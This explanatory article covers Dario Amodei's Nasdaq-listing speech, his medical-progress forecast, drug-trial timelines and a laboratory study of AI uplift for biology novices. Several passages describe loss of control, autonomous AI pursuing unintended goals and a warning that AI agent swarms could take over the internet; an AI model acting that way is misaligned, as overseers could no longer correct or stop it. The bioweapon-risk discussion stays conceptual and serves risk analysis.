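# The dangers Dario Amodei named alongside his November 2026 forecast of faster medical progress

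## What Amodei said at the Nasdaq opening bell

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq, he spoke shortly before ringing the opening bell. He forecast that AI could fit a hundred years of scientific and medical progress into ten. He also named three dangers: misuse by individuals or nation-states, economic disruption, and loss of control over the technology. He promised that Anthropic would go as slowly as safety requires.

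Anthropic was about five years old then. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), its seven founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. Amodei came to AI from biology. According to CMSWire, he had switched from theoretical physics to biology as a graduate student at Princeton, after his father died of an illness that became largely curable within four years. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, so a speech about dangers on the day of its share sale was somewhat less unusual than it would have been at another company.

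Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest in history, raising $81.34 billion. According to Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, 980 million shares were sold at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range that the company had first given investors. About $79.38 billion of the proceeds was due to Anthropic, before fees. The previous record holder, the rocket company SpaceX, had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17, up 17% on the offering price, valuing the company at $1.75 trillion. Amodei spoke before trading began, so when he said that the day had left the company in a stronger financial position, he can only have meant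 the money it had just raised.

### The terms he relied on

The forecast depends on Amodei's definition of *powerful AI*, which is AI that outperforms leading human experts in most fields and can work on long tasks by itself, in many copies at once. The term comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Sherwood News quotes the start of the essay's definition, an AI model "likely similar to today's LLMs in form". Large language models (LLMs), such as Claude, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Amodei coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for millions of powerful AI models working together.

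In 2024 that phrase stood for the promise of AI, but by January 2026 Amodei was also using it for the threat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, reported his view that each cluster of AI computers would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, and that such a country might pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The cures and the dangers in the Nasdaq speech would therefore come from the same kind of AI.

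A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months without changing. Developers train a model by running it through data and exercises until it has its abilities. They then deploy it, which means putting it to use with customers or among their own staff.

*Misuse* is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system for a harmful end, such as asking a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus in order to release it. Following a chatbot's bad medical advice in good faith is not misuse. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A model that deletes the wrong files but stops when an engineer tells it to is not an example, because people can still stop it.

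*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It mainly guards against loss of control. It helps less with misuse, because a model that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to cause serious harm, so developers add separate safeguards against dangerous requests.

### The remarks and the reporting of them

Anthropic shared the text of Amodei's remarks after its Nasdaq debut. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) cites a transcript that the technology site TechCrunch published. The Indian news agency ANI gave an unusually full account, published by Webindia123 as *Dario Amodei says Anthropic will not bend to business, political pressure* (2026). The Associated Press and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)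 quoted Amodei at the bell.

Where these accounts overlap, they agree almost word for word. The differences look like those between a script and its delivery. In ANI's version, Anthropic will not bend to "either business or political pressure", while NPR's has "either business nor political pressure". NPR and the Associated Press also include a lead-in, "to state it unequivocally", that ANI omits. None of these differences changes the meaning, so the quoted sentences are very reliable. But these reports only paraphrase the lists of dangers and safeguards and the explanation of the "race to the top", so the exact wording of those parts is less certain.

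Amodei said he believed that AI, once it is "sufficiently powerful" and works together with people, could fit a hundred years of progress in science and medicine into ten. He gave no start date, and on the plainest reading the decade begins once AI is powerful enough. As evidence, he said that researchers in protein folding, drug design, cancer genetics and clinical trial administration now use Claude to do in a fraction of the time what they did a few years ago. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) quotes him as saying that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", though he expects AI to speed those up substantially too. He had already argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even a country of geniuses would run into physical limits, such as the pace of biological experiments, and that intelligence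 "isn't magic fairy dust".

The dangers got much less space. Webindia123 covers them in a single sentence, as risks that the company recognises, and EconoTimes lists the same three in the same order. Both use the phrase "individuals or nation-states", so it is probably Amodei's own, or close to it. He does not give a probability or a date for any of the three in either account, or say which worries him most.

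After naming the dangers, at least in ANI's ordering, he credited Anthropic with making safety central since its founding and with developing safeguards against biological and cyber risks, as well as methods for testing alignment and examining how its models behave. The biological and cyber safeguards protect against misuse, and the alignment tests protect against loss of control, but nothing in the reported remarks addresses economic disruption. It is hard to see how a safeguard inside a model could prevent that, because a model that does a clerk's work so well that the clerk loses the job is doing what its makers and its user intended.

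These are Anthropic's statements about itself, and it was more guarded in its prospectus, the legal document for investors. NPR quotes its warning that there is "no assurance" that the safeguards "will prove adequate", or that the company will identify the right capabilities to restrict. Prospectuses list nearly everything that could go wrong, so Anthropic isn't admitting much here, but the warning is consistent with Amodei's remark at the bell that the "most difficult safety work lies ahead of us".

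Amodei said there is a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are "obsessed with safety", as he said Anthropic had been "from the start". His argument assumes that safety work succeeds if people do enough of it. Someone who doubts that the hardest problems can be solved in time could accept that effort makes a large difference and still expect a bad result. Amodei seems to answer this worry by promising that Anthropic will "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" until it is confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. In the ABC News account, this promise comes directly after the line about the most difficult work and opens with "And". He added that the listing "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

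Amodei called the whole approach a "race to the top", in contrast to a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their standards for fear of falling behind. The hope is that a careful and successful company will lead its rivals to raise their standards to match its own. In ANI's paraphrase, the aim is for the entire industry to build increasingly capable systems while keeping strong safety standards, so the race would increase capability too. Amodei had described the strategy in much the same way in a September essay, where he wrote of showing that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". A record share sale is excellent evidence of commercial success, but it doesn't show whether the company is building carefully.

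News coverage of the speech includes some phrases that Amodei did not use in it. "Human risks" is the wording of Open Magazine's headline, not Amodei's. It could mean risks to humans or risks from humans, and the second reading leaves out loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system. NPR writes that Anthropic acknowledged it might lose control of its own models, but the sentence NPR quotes in support is vaguer. It says that safeguards may fall short and constraints may not hold, which could refer to a user getting round a constraint as well as a model doing so. ABC News places the comparison with a driver who could do 200 miles an hour and chooses 90 next to lines from the speech, but Amodei made it in a CNBC interview the same day.

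### Three dangers at Nasdaq, five in January

*Machines of Loving Grace* is the background to the medical half of the speech, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) is the background to the dangers. The second essay, which came out ten months before the listing, tries to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a plan against them. Its title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei thinks humanity is entering such a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and doubts whether its institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He also warns against "doomerism", which he uses to mean both believing that doom is certain and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The essay covers five categories of risk, compared with three in the speech.

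| Category in the January essay | What it covers | Counterpart in the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | AI systems that act on goals their makers did not intend | Loss of control |
| Misuse for destruction | People who use AI to kill or to wreck on a large scale | Misuse |
| Misuse to seize power | People or organisations that use AI to gain or keep power over others | Misuse, in part |
| Economic disruption | Lost jobs, and wealth that gathers in few hands | Economic disruption |
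| Indirect effects | Side effects of very fast change, even where the other four go well | None |

Merging the two kinds of misuse loses the most information. The essay sorts misuse by purpose, either destruction or seizing power, while the speech sorts it by who commits it, which doesn't determine the purpose. A state can use AI purely to destroy, for instance by sabotaging another country's power grid, and a company that controls the most capable models could try to seize power. The speech's phrase "individuals or nation-states" leaves out companies, including Anthropic. Someone who knew only the speech would probably picture a terrorist or a team of government hackers, and would be less likely to picture a government that uses AI to watch and rule its own citizens, which that government would not call misuse. The safeguards Amodei listed have a similar emphasis, because biological and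 cyber defences mostly guard against destruction.

Amodei did not mention indirect effects, the vaguest of the five categories and the easiest to leave out of a speech. This category is also the closest to his medical forecast. A hundred years of progress in biology within ten could itself unsettle a society, for example by making lives much longer, even if nobody misused AI and no system malfunctioned.

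Autonomous AI, the first of five dangers in the essay, became "loss of control," the last of three in the speech. The order of a one-sentence list is weak evidence of anything, particularly as the promise about pace returns to human control. The change of name may matter slightly more, because "loss of control" describes what people can no longer do rather than what the system does, and leaves open whether the fault lies in the machine or in the people who were supposed to supervise it.

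The speech also lacks the numbers Amodei had given earlier in the year. In January he predicted that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, as Fortune (2026) reported. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and use them to take over the whole internet, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). Counted from mid-September, the early end of that range falls in March 2027, about four months after the speech. A ceremony may be the wrong place for such figures, but a warning with no date or probability cannot be proven wrong, so anyone who wants to check Amodei's warnings against events has to start from what he said in January and September.

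## The promise of a century of medical progress in a decade

Amodei first made the forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Both ends of the range amount to a tenfold speed-up, and in his 2026 Nasdaq speech he used the upper end, a century in a decade. The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. He also wrote that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

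### What limits biology besides intelligence

Amodei asks what would limit progress in biology if the field suddenly had far more intelligence available. He uses an example from economics, in which an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots.

The speed of the physical world would limit medical progress even with AI's help. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years or even decades. Good data is also scarce, because thousands of other processes in the body obscure the one a biologist wants to measure. The body's chemistry is so interconnected that nobody can change one part of it with predictable results. Clinical trials, which test treatments on people, add more paperwork and regulation than Amodei thinks necessary. He expects all these limits to be severe at first and to ease as AI finds ways around some of them,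 for example by inventing a test in a dish that replaces one in live animals.

Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few major discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, like the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of it. He thinks hundreds more are waiting for someone clever enough to make them, and he gives three reasons. First, the same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Third, the successful projects were often small and unfashionable, so money can't have been the main ingredient.

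These reasons are suggestive, but they don't separate intelligence from circumstances very well. Researchers who make one big discovery get better laboratories and students, which would help them make a second. Discoveries also look more obvious in hindsight. Amodei mentions that the scientific community delayed some discoveries by refusing to support them, and gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. More brilliant ideas wouldn't obviously help if too few people were willing to fund them.

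Amodei's better evidence is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins much better than decades of human modelling had. He admits it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. The AI he has in mind would do nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and running them through laboratory robots or human assistants.

He stops at tenfold because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments need several attempts. He is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year. Some readers think he is too cautious. One objection in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, is that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. He addresses this in a footnote to the essay, saying that AI will probably help to build better AI, but with less effect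 than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

### From the essay to the investor video

Amodei repeated the forecast on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, where he added that AI might help double the human lifespan, and again in a September 2026 essay, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), a Chinese news report. Between the two, he conceded that there was little to show for the forecast yet.

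On 15 August 2026, Amodei conceded on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, Anthropic included, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*). He called the line that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive, and wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) describes the post as a reply to critics who said his own warnings had fed public hostility to AI. An OpenAI employee replied to him that drug companies produce medical advances all the time and people still distrust them.

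Three months later, Amodei repeated the forecast to investors in a 42-minute roadshow video, the pitch a company makes before it sells shares, which Anthropic released on 10 November. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes the passage that drew attention, in which Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

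Coverage both overstated and understated Amodei's forecast. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) uses "eliminate", which he didn't say. An X post with about 2.5 million views, reproduced in Marcus's *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), uses "cured", which isn't in his forecast either. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) replaces his "will" with "could" and describes a much weaker result.

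The stronger versions are closer to what he said. He used the word "will", "I think" qualifies only the date, and "less than a decade" is a slightly tighter deadline than the headlines' "within a decade". "Relics of the past" could be read as something less than elimination, since in the 2024 essay he hoped that disease would one day sound the way "scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague" sounds now, and people still occasionally catch plague. In the video he said "if we do this right" about creating an "age of miracles", but he attached no such condition to the sentence about the four diseases.

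The deadline had barely moved since 2024, when Amodei wrote in his essay that his list of advances might arrive in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036. The video's "less than a decade" ends in November 2036. But the essay called its timeline aggressive and made it depend on powerful AI arriving early. It also set a different aim for each disease. According to EconoTimes, these were eliminating most cancers, though rare or difficult ones might persist; preventing Alzheimer's, because existing damage could be hard to undo; improving treatments for heart disease; and curing or preventing most mental illness. The difference between the essay and the video matters a great deal to people who already have Alzheimer's.

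Anthropic was more careful in writing. On the website for its share offering, it says AI "could" bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well". The founders' letter includes the phrase "potentially curing" in a passage that *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length.

The company also has a growing commercial interest in the forecast. It has bought several biotech start-ups, opened a laboratory in San Francisco and, in October, begun its own drug discovery work, according to the Korean report *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것* (박, 2026), which draws on Business Insider. The day after the listing, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) described curing diseases as the company's plan for sustaining growth. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what Amodei wrote in 2024 than to what he said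 in a sales video, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

Amodei's remarks at Nasdaq, nine days after the video, were closer to the essay because they included his condition about powerful AI and his caveat about early results.

### The story of his father

Asked in a CBS interview on 13 September 2026 how much personal responsibility he felt, Amodei said that his father, Riccardo, who died in 2006, had died of hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. He said treatment cured about 40% of patients at the time, and that within a few years someone invented a drug that raised the figure to 95%. He added that he had had early-stage cancer himself and might have died of it had he lived in 1950. These remarks appear in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese version of the transcript published by 龙. CBS News' own write-up, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), concentrates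 on his call to slow down.

Earlier accounts differ a little. Fortune (2025) gives the original cure rate as 50% and dates the improvement to three or four years after the death. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* also gives 50%, and calls the illness rare, although hepatitis C is not rare. The difference hardly matters, because the standard drugs of 2006 cured between 40% and 50% of patients with the most common American strain of the virus.

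The drug that best fits his description is sofosbuvir, which chemists at Pharmasset first made in 2007. Doctors first gave it to people in about 2010, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in December 2013. Combinations that cured around 95% of patients followed in 2014. So "three or four years" roughly fits the start of human testing, and in the Chinese transcript he does describe a drug being invented. But an ordinary patient would have waited seven or eight years after 2006.

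Amodei tells the story to show that medical progress can come slightly too late to save people. In Big Technology's account, he says that whoever worked on the cure saved many people "but could have saved even more". He also uses the story against people who call him a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down. According to Fortune, the label makes him very angry, and he tells the story to explain why. It implies that slowing AI down would mean more people die before cures arrive, and he must weigh those deaths against the dangers.

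Singh's practical test is how much of those three or four years Anthropic could help a scientist save. Sofosbuvir's history suggests the answer depends on which years. Even instant trials would not have saved Riccardo Amodei, because nobody had made the molecule when he died. Faster chemistry alone would have left later patients waiting about three years for trials and review.

### How much faster a drug could arrive

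A made-up example shows why the two stages have to be considered separately. If a drug takes 5 years to discover and 7 years to get through trials and review, it takes 12 years in all. If AI then makes discovery ten times as fast and trials and review twice as fast, the first stage takes half a year and the second takes three and a half. The drug arrives after 4 years, which is a threefold gain. Speeding up discovery further would barely help, since even instant discovery would save only another half a year. The whole process would be ten times as fast only if trials and review also became ten times as fast.

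But the number of drugs that arrive doesn't depend only on how long each one takes. A laboratory that finds a candidate in half a year could work on many at once, and if ten times as many candidates enter trials and succeed at the usual rate, ten times as many drugs will eventually come out. The forecast could therefore hold even if trials stay slow. Amodei relies on this reasoning in the essay when he writes that "massive parallelism" may be possible even with the unavoidable delays.

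The delay still reduces the number of new drugs that arrive, because a decade is short. The table below extends the example, and all its numbers are illustrative. The assumptions are that ten times as many candidates start on the first day of the decade, that discovery takes half a year, and that drugs keep arriving at the old rate until the first new ones are ready.

| Time for trials and review | Time per drug | Gain per drug | Drugs in ten years, counted in years of output at the old rate | Full rounds of discovery and testing that fit in ten years |
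|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years (no faster) | 7.5 years | 1.6 times | about 33 | 1 |
| 3.5 years (twice as fast) | 4 years | 3 times | 64 | 2 |
| 1 year (seven times as fast) | 1.5 years | 8 times | about 87 | 6 |

If trials run twice as fast, the decade produces 64 ordinary years' worth of drugs, within the range of 50 to 100 years that Amodei gave in 2024. It produces about 33 years' worth if trials run no faster than today, with most of those drugs arriving near the end of the decade.

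The last column gives less support to Amodei's forecast. A century at the old pace has room for eight full rounds in which researchers learn from one drug's trial and design a better one, while a decade with four-year rounds has room for two. So the decade could match much of a century in the number of drugs and still give researchers far fewer chances to improve on earlier ones. Amodei thinks "a few tries" are enough. That may be true for a disease whose cause is well understood, but it seems optimistic for Alzheimer's or schizophrenia, where researchers still argue about the cause.

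The example also assumes that someone can run ten times as many trials. This would require more doctors and factories, and ten times as many patients unless the trials get smaller.

### What trials of AI-designed drugs have found

Drug trials come in three phases. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third tests it on a large group. The clearest evidence from 2025 comes from the second phase. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues tested rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets steadily worse. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to pick the protein to target and to design the molecule. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who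 received which. At the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

This is a promising result from a very small trial. The trial was mainly meant to check safety, and the margins of error around the two averages overlap. It gives little evidence about whether the drug will help people live longer, and finding that out would take a larger, longer trial.

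Rentosertib's timetable also looks a lot like the worked example. Insilico took only about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, which it chose in early 2021. The phase 2 results came out more than four years later, in June 2025, with the largest trials still ahead.

At least one drug discovered partly by computational methods has gone further. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its discoverers had used physics simulations along with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how strictly the term is defined. Others have failed. In May 2025 Recursion, an American company that uses AI to find new uses for existing compounds, dropped its treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

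Judging whether AI raises a drug's odds of success requires results from many drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues counted results across the industry in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the 10 that had completed phase 2, 4 succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to rule out a large improvement in phase 2. Still, the pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but is not yet much better than people at working out what causes a disease. The forecast depends far more on working out the causes of disease than on designing tolerable molecules.

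Measured time savings are harder to find. Anthropic's founders write in their letter to investors that the company's work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", as Constantin notes. If that saves three months, the 12-year drug in the example arrives 2% sooner. The savings Amodei described at Nasdaq, of research done in a fraction of the time, are based on scientists' experience, not a controlled comparison.

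Turner also quotes the prospectus, which claims that Claude helped find a "molecular machine" that might become a gene-editing tool. In the September interview, Amodei mentioned progress on protein binding, an early step in designing drugs. He also acknowledged that biology students complain the company's safeguards make its models unusable. The molecular machine and the protein-binding work are both years from reaching patients, so they fit his description of early results.

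### Whether trials and institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is transformative and will keep getting more capable quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, that would mean how fast hospitals recruit patients, regulators judge evidence and health services adopt new treatments. If they are right, faster discovery would mostly add to the number of treatments waiting to be tested, approved and adopted.

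Drug developers said much the same after the investor video. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, collected their reactions in a post that likens Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos and went to prison for fraud. His selection is hostile, but several of the people in it are enthusiastic about AI. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the forecast "not likely" and wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, called curing all these diseases in ten years impossible. Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach did too, according to Constantin. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, thinks it is more realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease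 that people live with, like HIV.

According to one anonymous account in Marcus's collection, the 20 most recently approved drugs took a median of 10 years and a mean of 14 to go from the first human test to US approval. The account doesn't list the drugs, so the figures need some caution. At that median pace, a drug first tested in humans on the day of the video would win approval in November 2036, at the end of Amodei's decade.

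Rich Law, another critic, wrote that data exists for less than 1% of biology, which would hold back discovery before any drug reached a trial.

Amodei had responded in 2024 to the objection that clinical trials are slow. He agrees, and partly blames bureaucracy, but he thinks much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to show that it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well needs a smaller study and gets through review faster. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. He writes that with delays of about a year per drug, radical change in 5 to 10 years is quite possible.

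The statistics support him on the size of trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. An effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and an effect of 0.6 needs about 44. If new drugs worked roughly three times as well as today's, the health system could run ten times as many trials with about the same number of patients. Sofosbuvir, which worked extremely well, went from first human test to approval in about three years.

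His answer is weaker on safety and on the time trials take to show results. To be 95% sure of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works. The COVID vaccines met that standard quickly because tens of thousands of people volunteered during the pandemic, when infections came fast enough to show within months whether the vaccines worked. Hepatitis C treatments could also be tested quickly, because a blood test shows within weeks of treatment whether the virus has gone.

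Few of the conditions in the investor video are like that. Amodei wants to prevent Alzheimer's, and a prevention trial has to run until enough people on the placebo fall ill, which can take many years in healthy volunteers. He hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will predict what happens in people and reduce the need for repeated trials, particularly for ageing, where the same problem is even worse. But before such a model could replace a long trial, regulators would need evidence that its predictions come true, and that evidence is also slow to collect for a slow disease.

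## Misuse by individuals and the case of biological weapons

Misuse is the danger most closely tied to Amodei's medical forecast, because biology is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can be used to help or harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. An AI capable of the medical progress Amodei forecast could also do much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon.

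*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other tools such as web search. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if its answer looks alarming.

### The wish to kill and the skill to do it

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that killing on a very large scale takes motive and ability, and that very few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. His exceptions are Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have organised the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None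 of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this was because they couldn't make or get one.

A powerful AI could supply the missing skill. Amodei worries that, besides revealing facts, a model could guide an ordinary person through a process lasting weeks or months, fixing mistakes along the way, much as technical support helps someone who doesn't understand computers. The "disturbed loner", as he calls this person, would then have the ability of a trained virologist without the temperament that usually comes with it.

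Some made-up numbers show why this worries him. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, and one in 100,000 has the skill to do it with biology. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 people with the wish and, on average, 0.08 with both, so probably nobody. If AI raises the share of people with the skill to one in ten, 800 people have both, even though the number with the wish is still 8,000.

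Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, so that skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death. This is the weaker part of his argument, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him conceding that there is "evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well-educated". But the argument doesn't depend on the correlation, because as long as the skill is rare, spreading it widely greatly increases the number of people who have both the ability and the motive.

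He also answers sceptics, who said in 2023 that all the necessary information was already on Google. He replies that the practical know-how was never there, and that by the end of that year models were adding to what a search could find for some steps. Sceptics then said that AI offered only theory. He answers with Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That ratio means little without a starting point, because if a novice had one chance in 10,000, tripling it would give only three in 10,000.

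Another objection is that society can block these weapons in other ways, for example by making companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what customers order. Amodei supports such a requirement, but the United States doesn't have one. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 flu. He expects little from defences after an attack, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment take a lot of organising.

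The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that dangerous people may not want to use biological weapons. An attacker might catch the disease, couldn't easily choose the victims, and would need months of patience that most disturbed people don't have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are very patient. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he claims that across millions of people and a few years, there is a serious risk of a major attack that could kill millions.

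If only one in a hundred of the 800 people in the made-up example would see such a project through, 8 are left. That is still a hundred times the original 0.08, but the argument depends heavily on follow-through, which is very hard to measure in advance. Researchers can measure uplift more directly.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

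The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedure, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

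The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| What the researchers had assumed for those tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
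| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no visible difference to the main result, but the trial could easily have missed a real one because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result is good evidence against the enormous effect some people feared, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

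There were signs of a moderate effect. The group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

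The range includes the doubling that Amodei mentions but not the tripling. The comparison is rough because most earlier public studies with human participants tested written plans or information searches, and writing a good plan is much easier than growing healthy cells in a dish.

The participants' experience helps explain why the models didn't help them more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to do the physical work. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to it. Heavier users did no better than light ones, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

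The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even the few participants who succeeded had not shown that they could carry out a whole project alone. But a determined person could take far longer than the trial's eight weeks and might learn to use the models better than participants did with only four hours of training. One of the two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to the researchers, no authority over the design.

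### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended. By November 2026 these models were several generations old. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to beginners using those models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

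Some of the obstacles have probably shrunk since then. Better models make fewer mistakes in DNA sequences, but they may not help much with poor manual technique. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that people overestimate how much a chatbot's good answers help a beginner in the lab. Experts expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it didn't.

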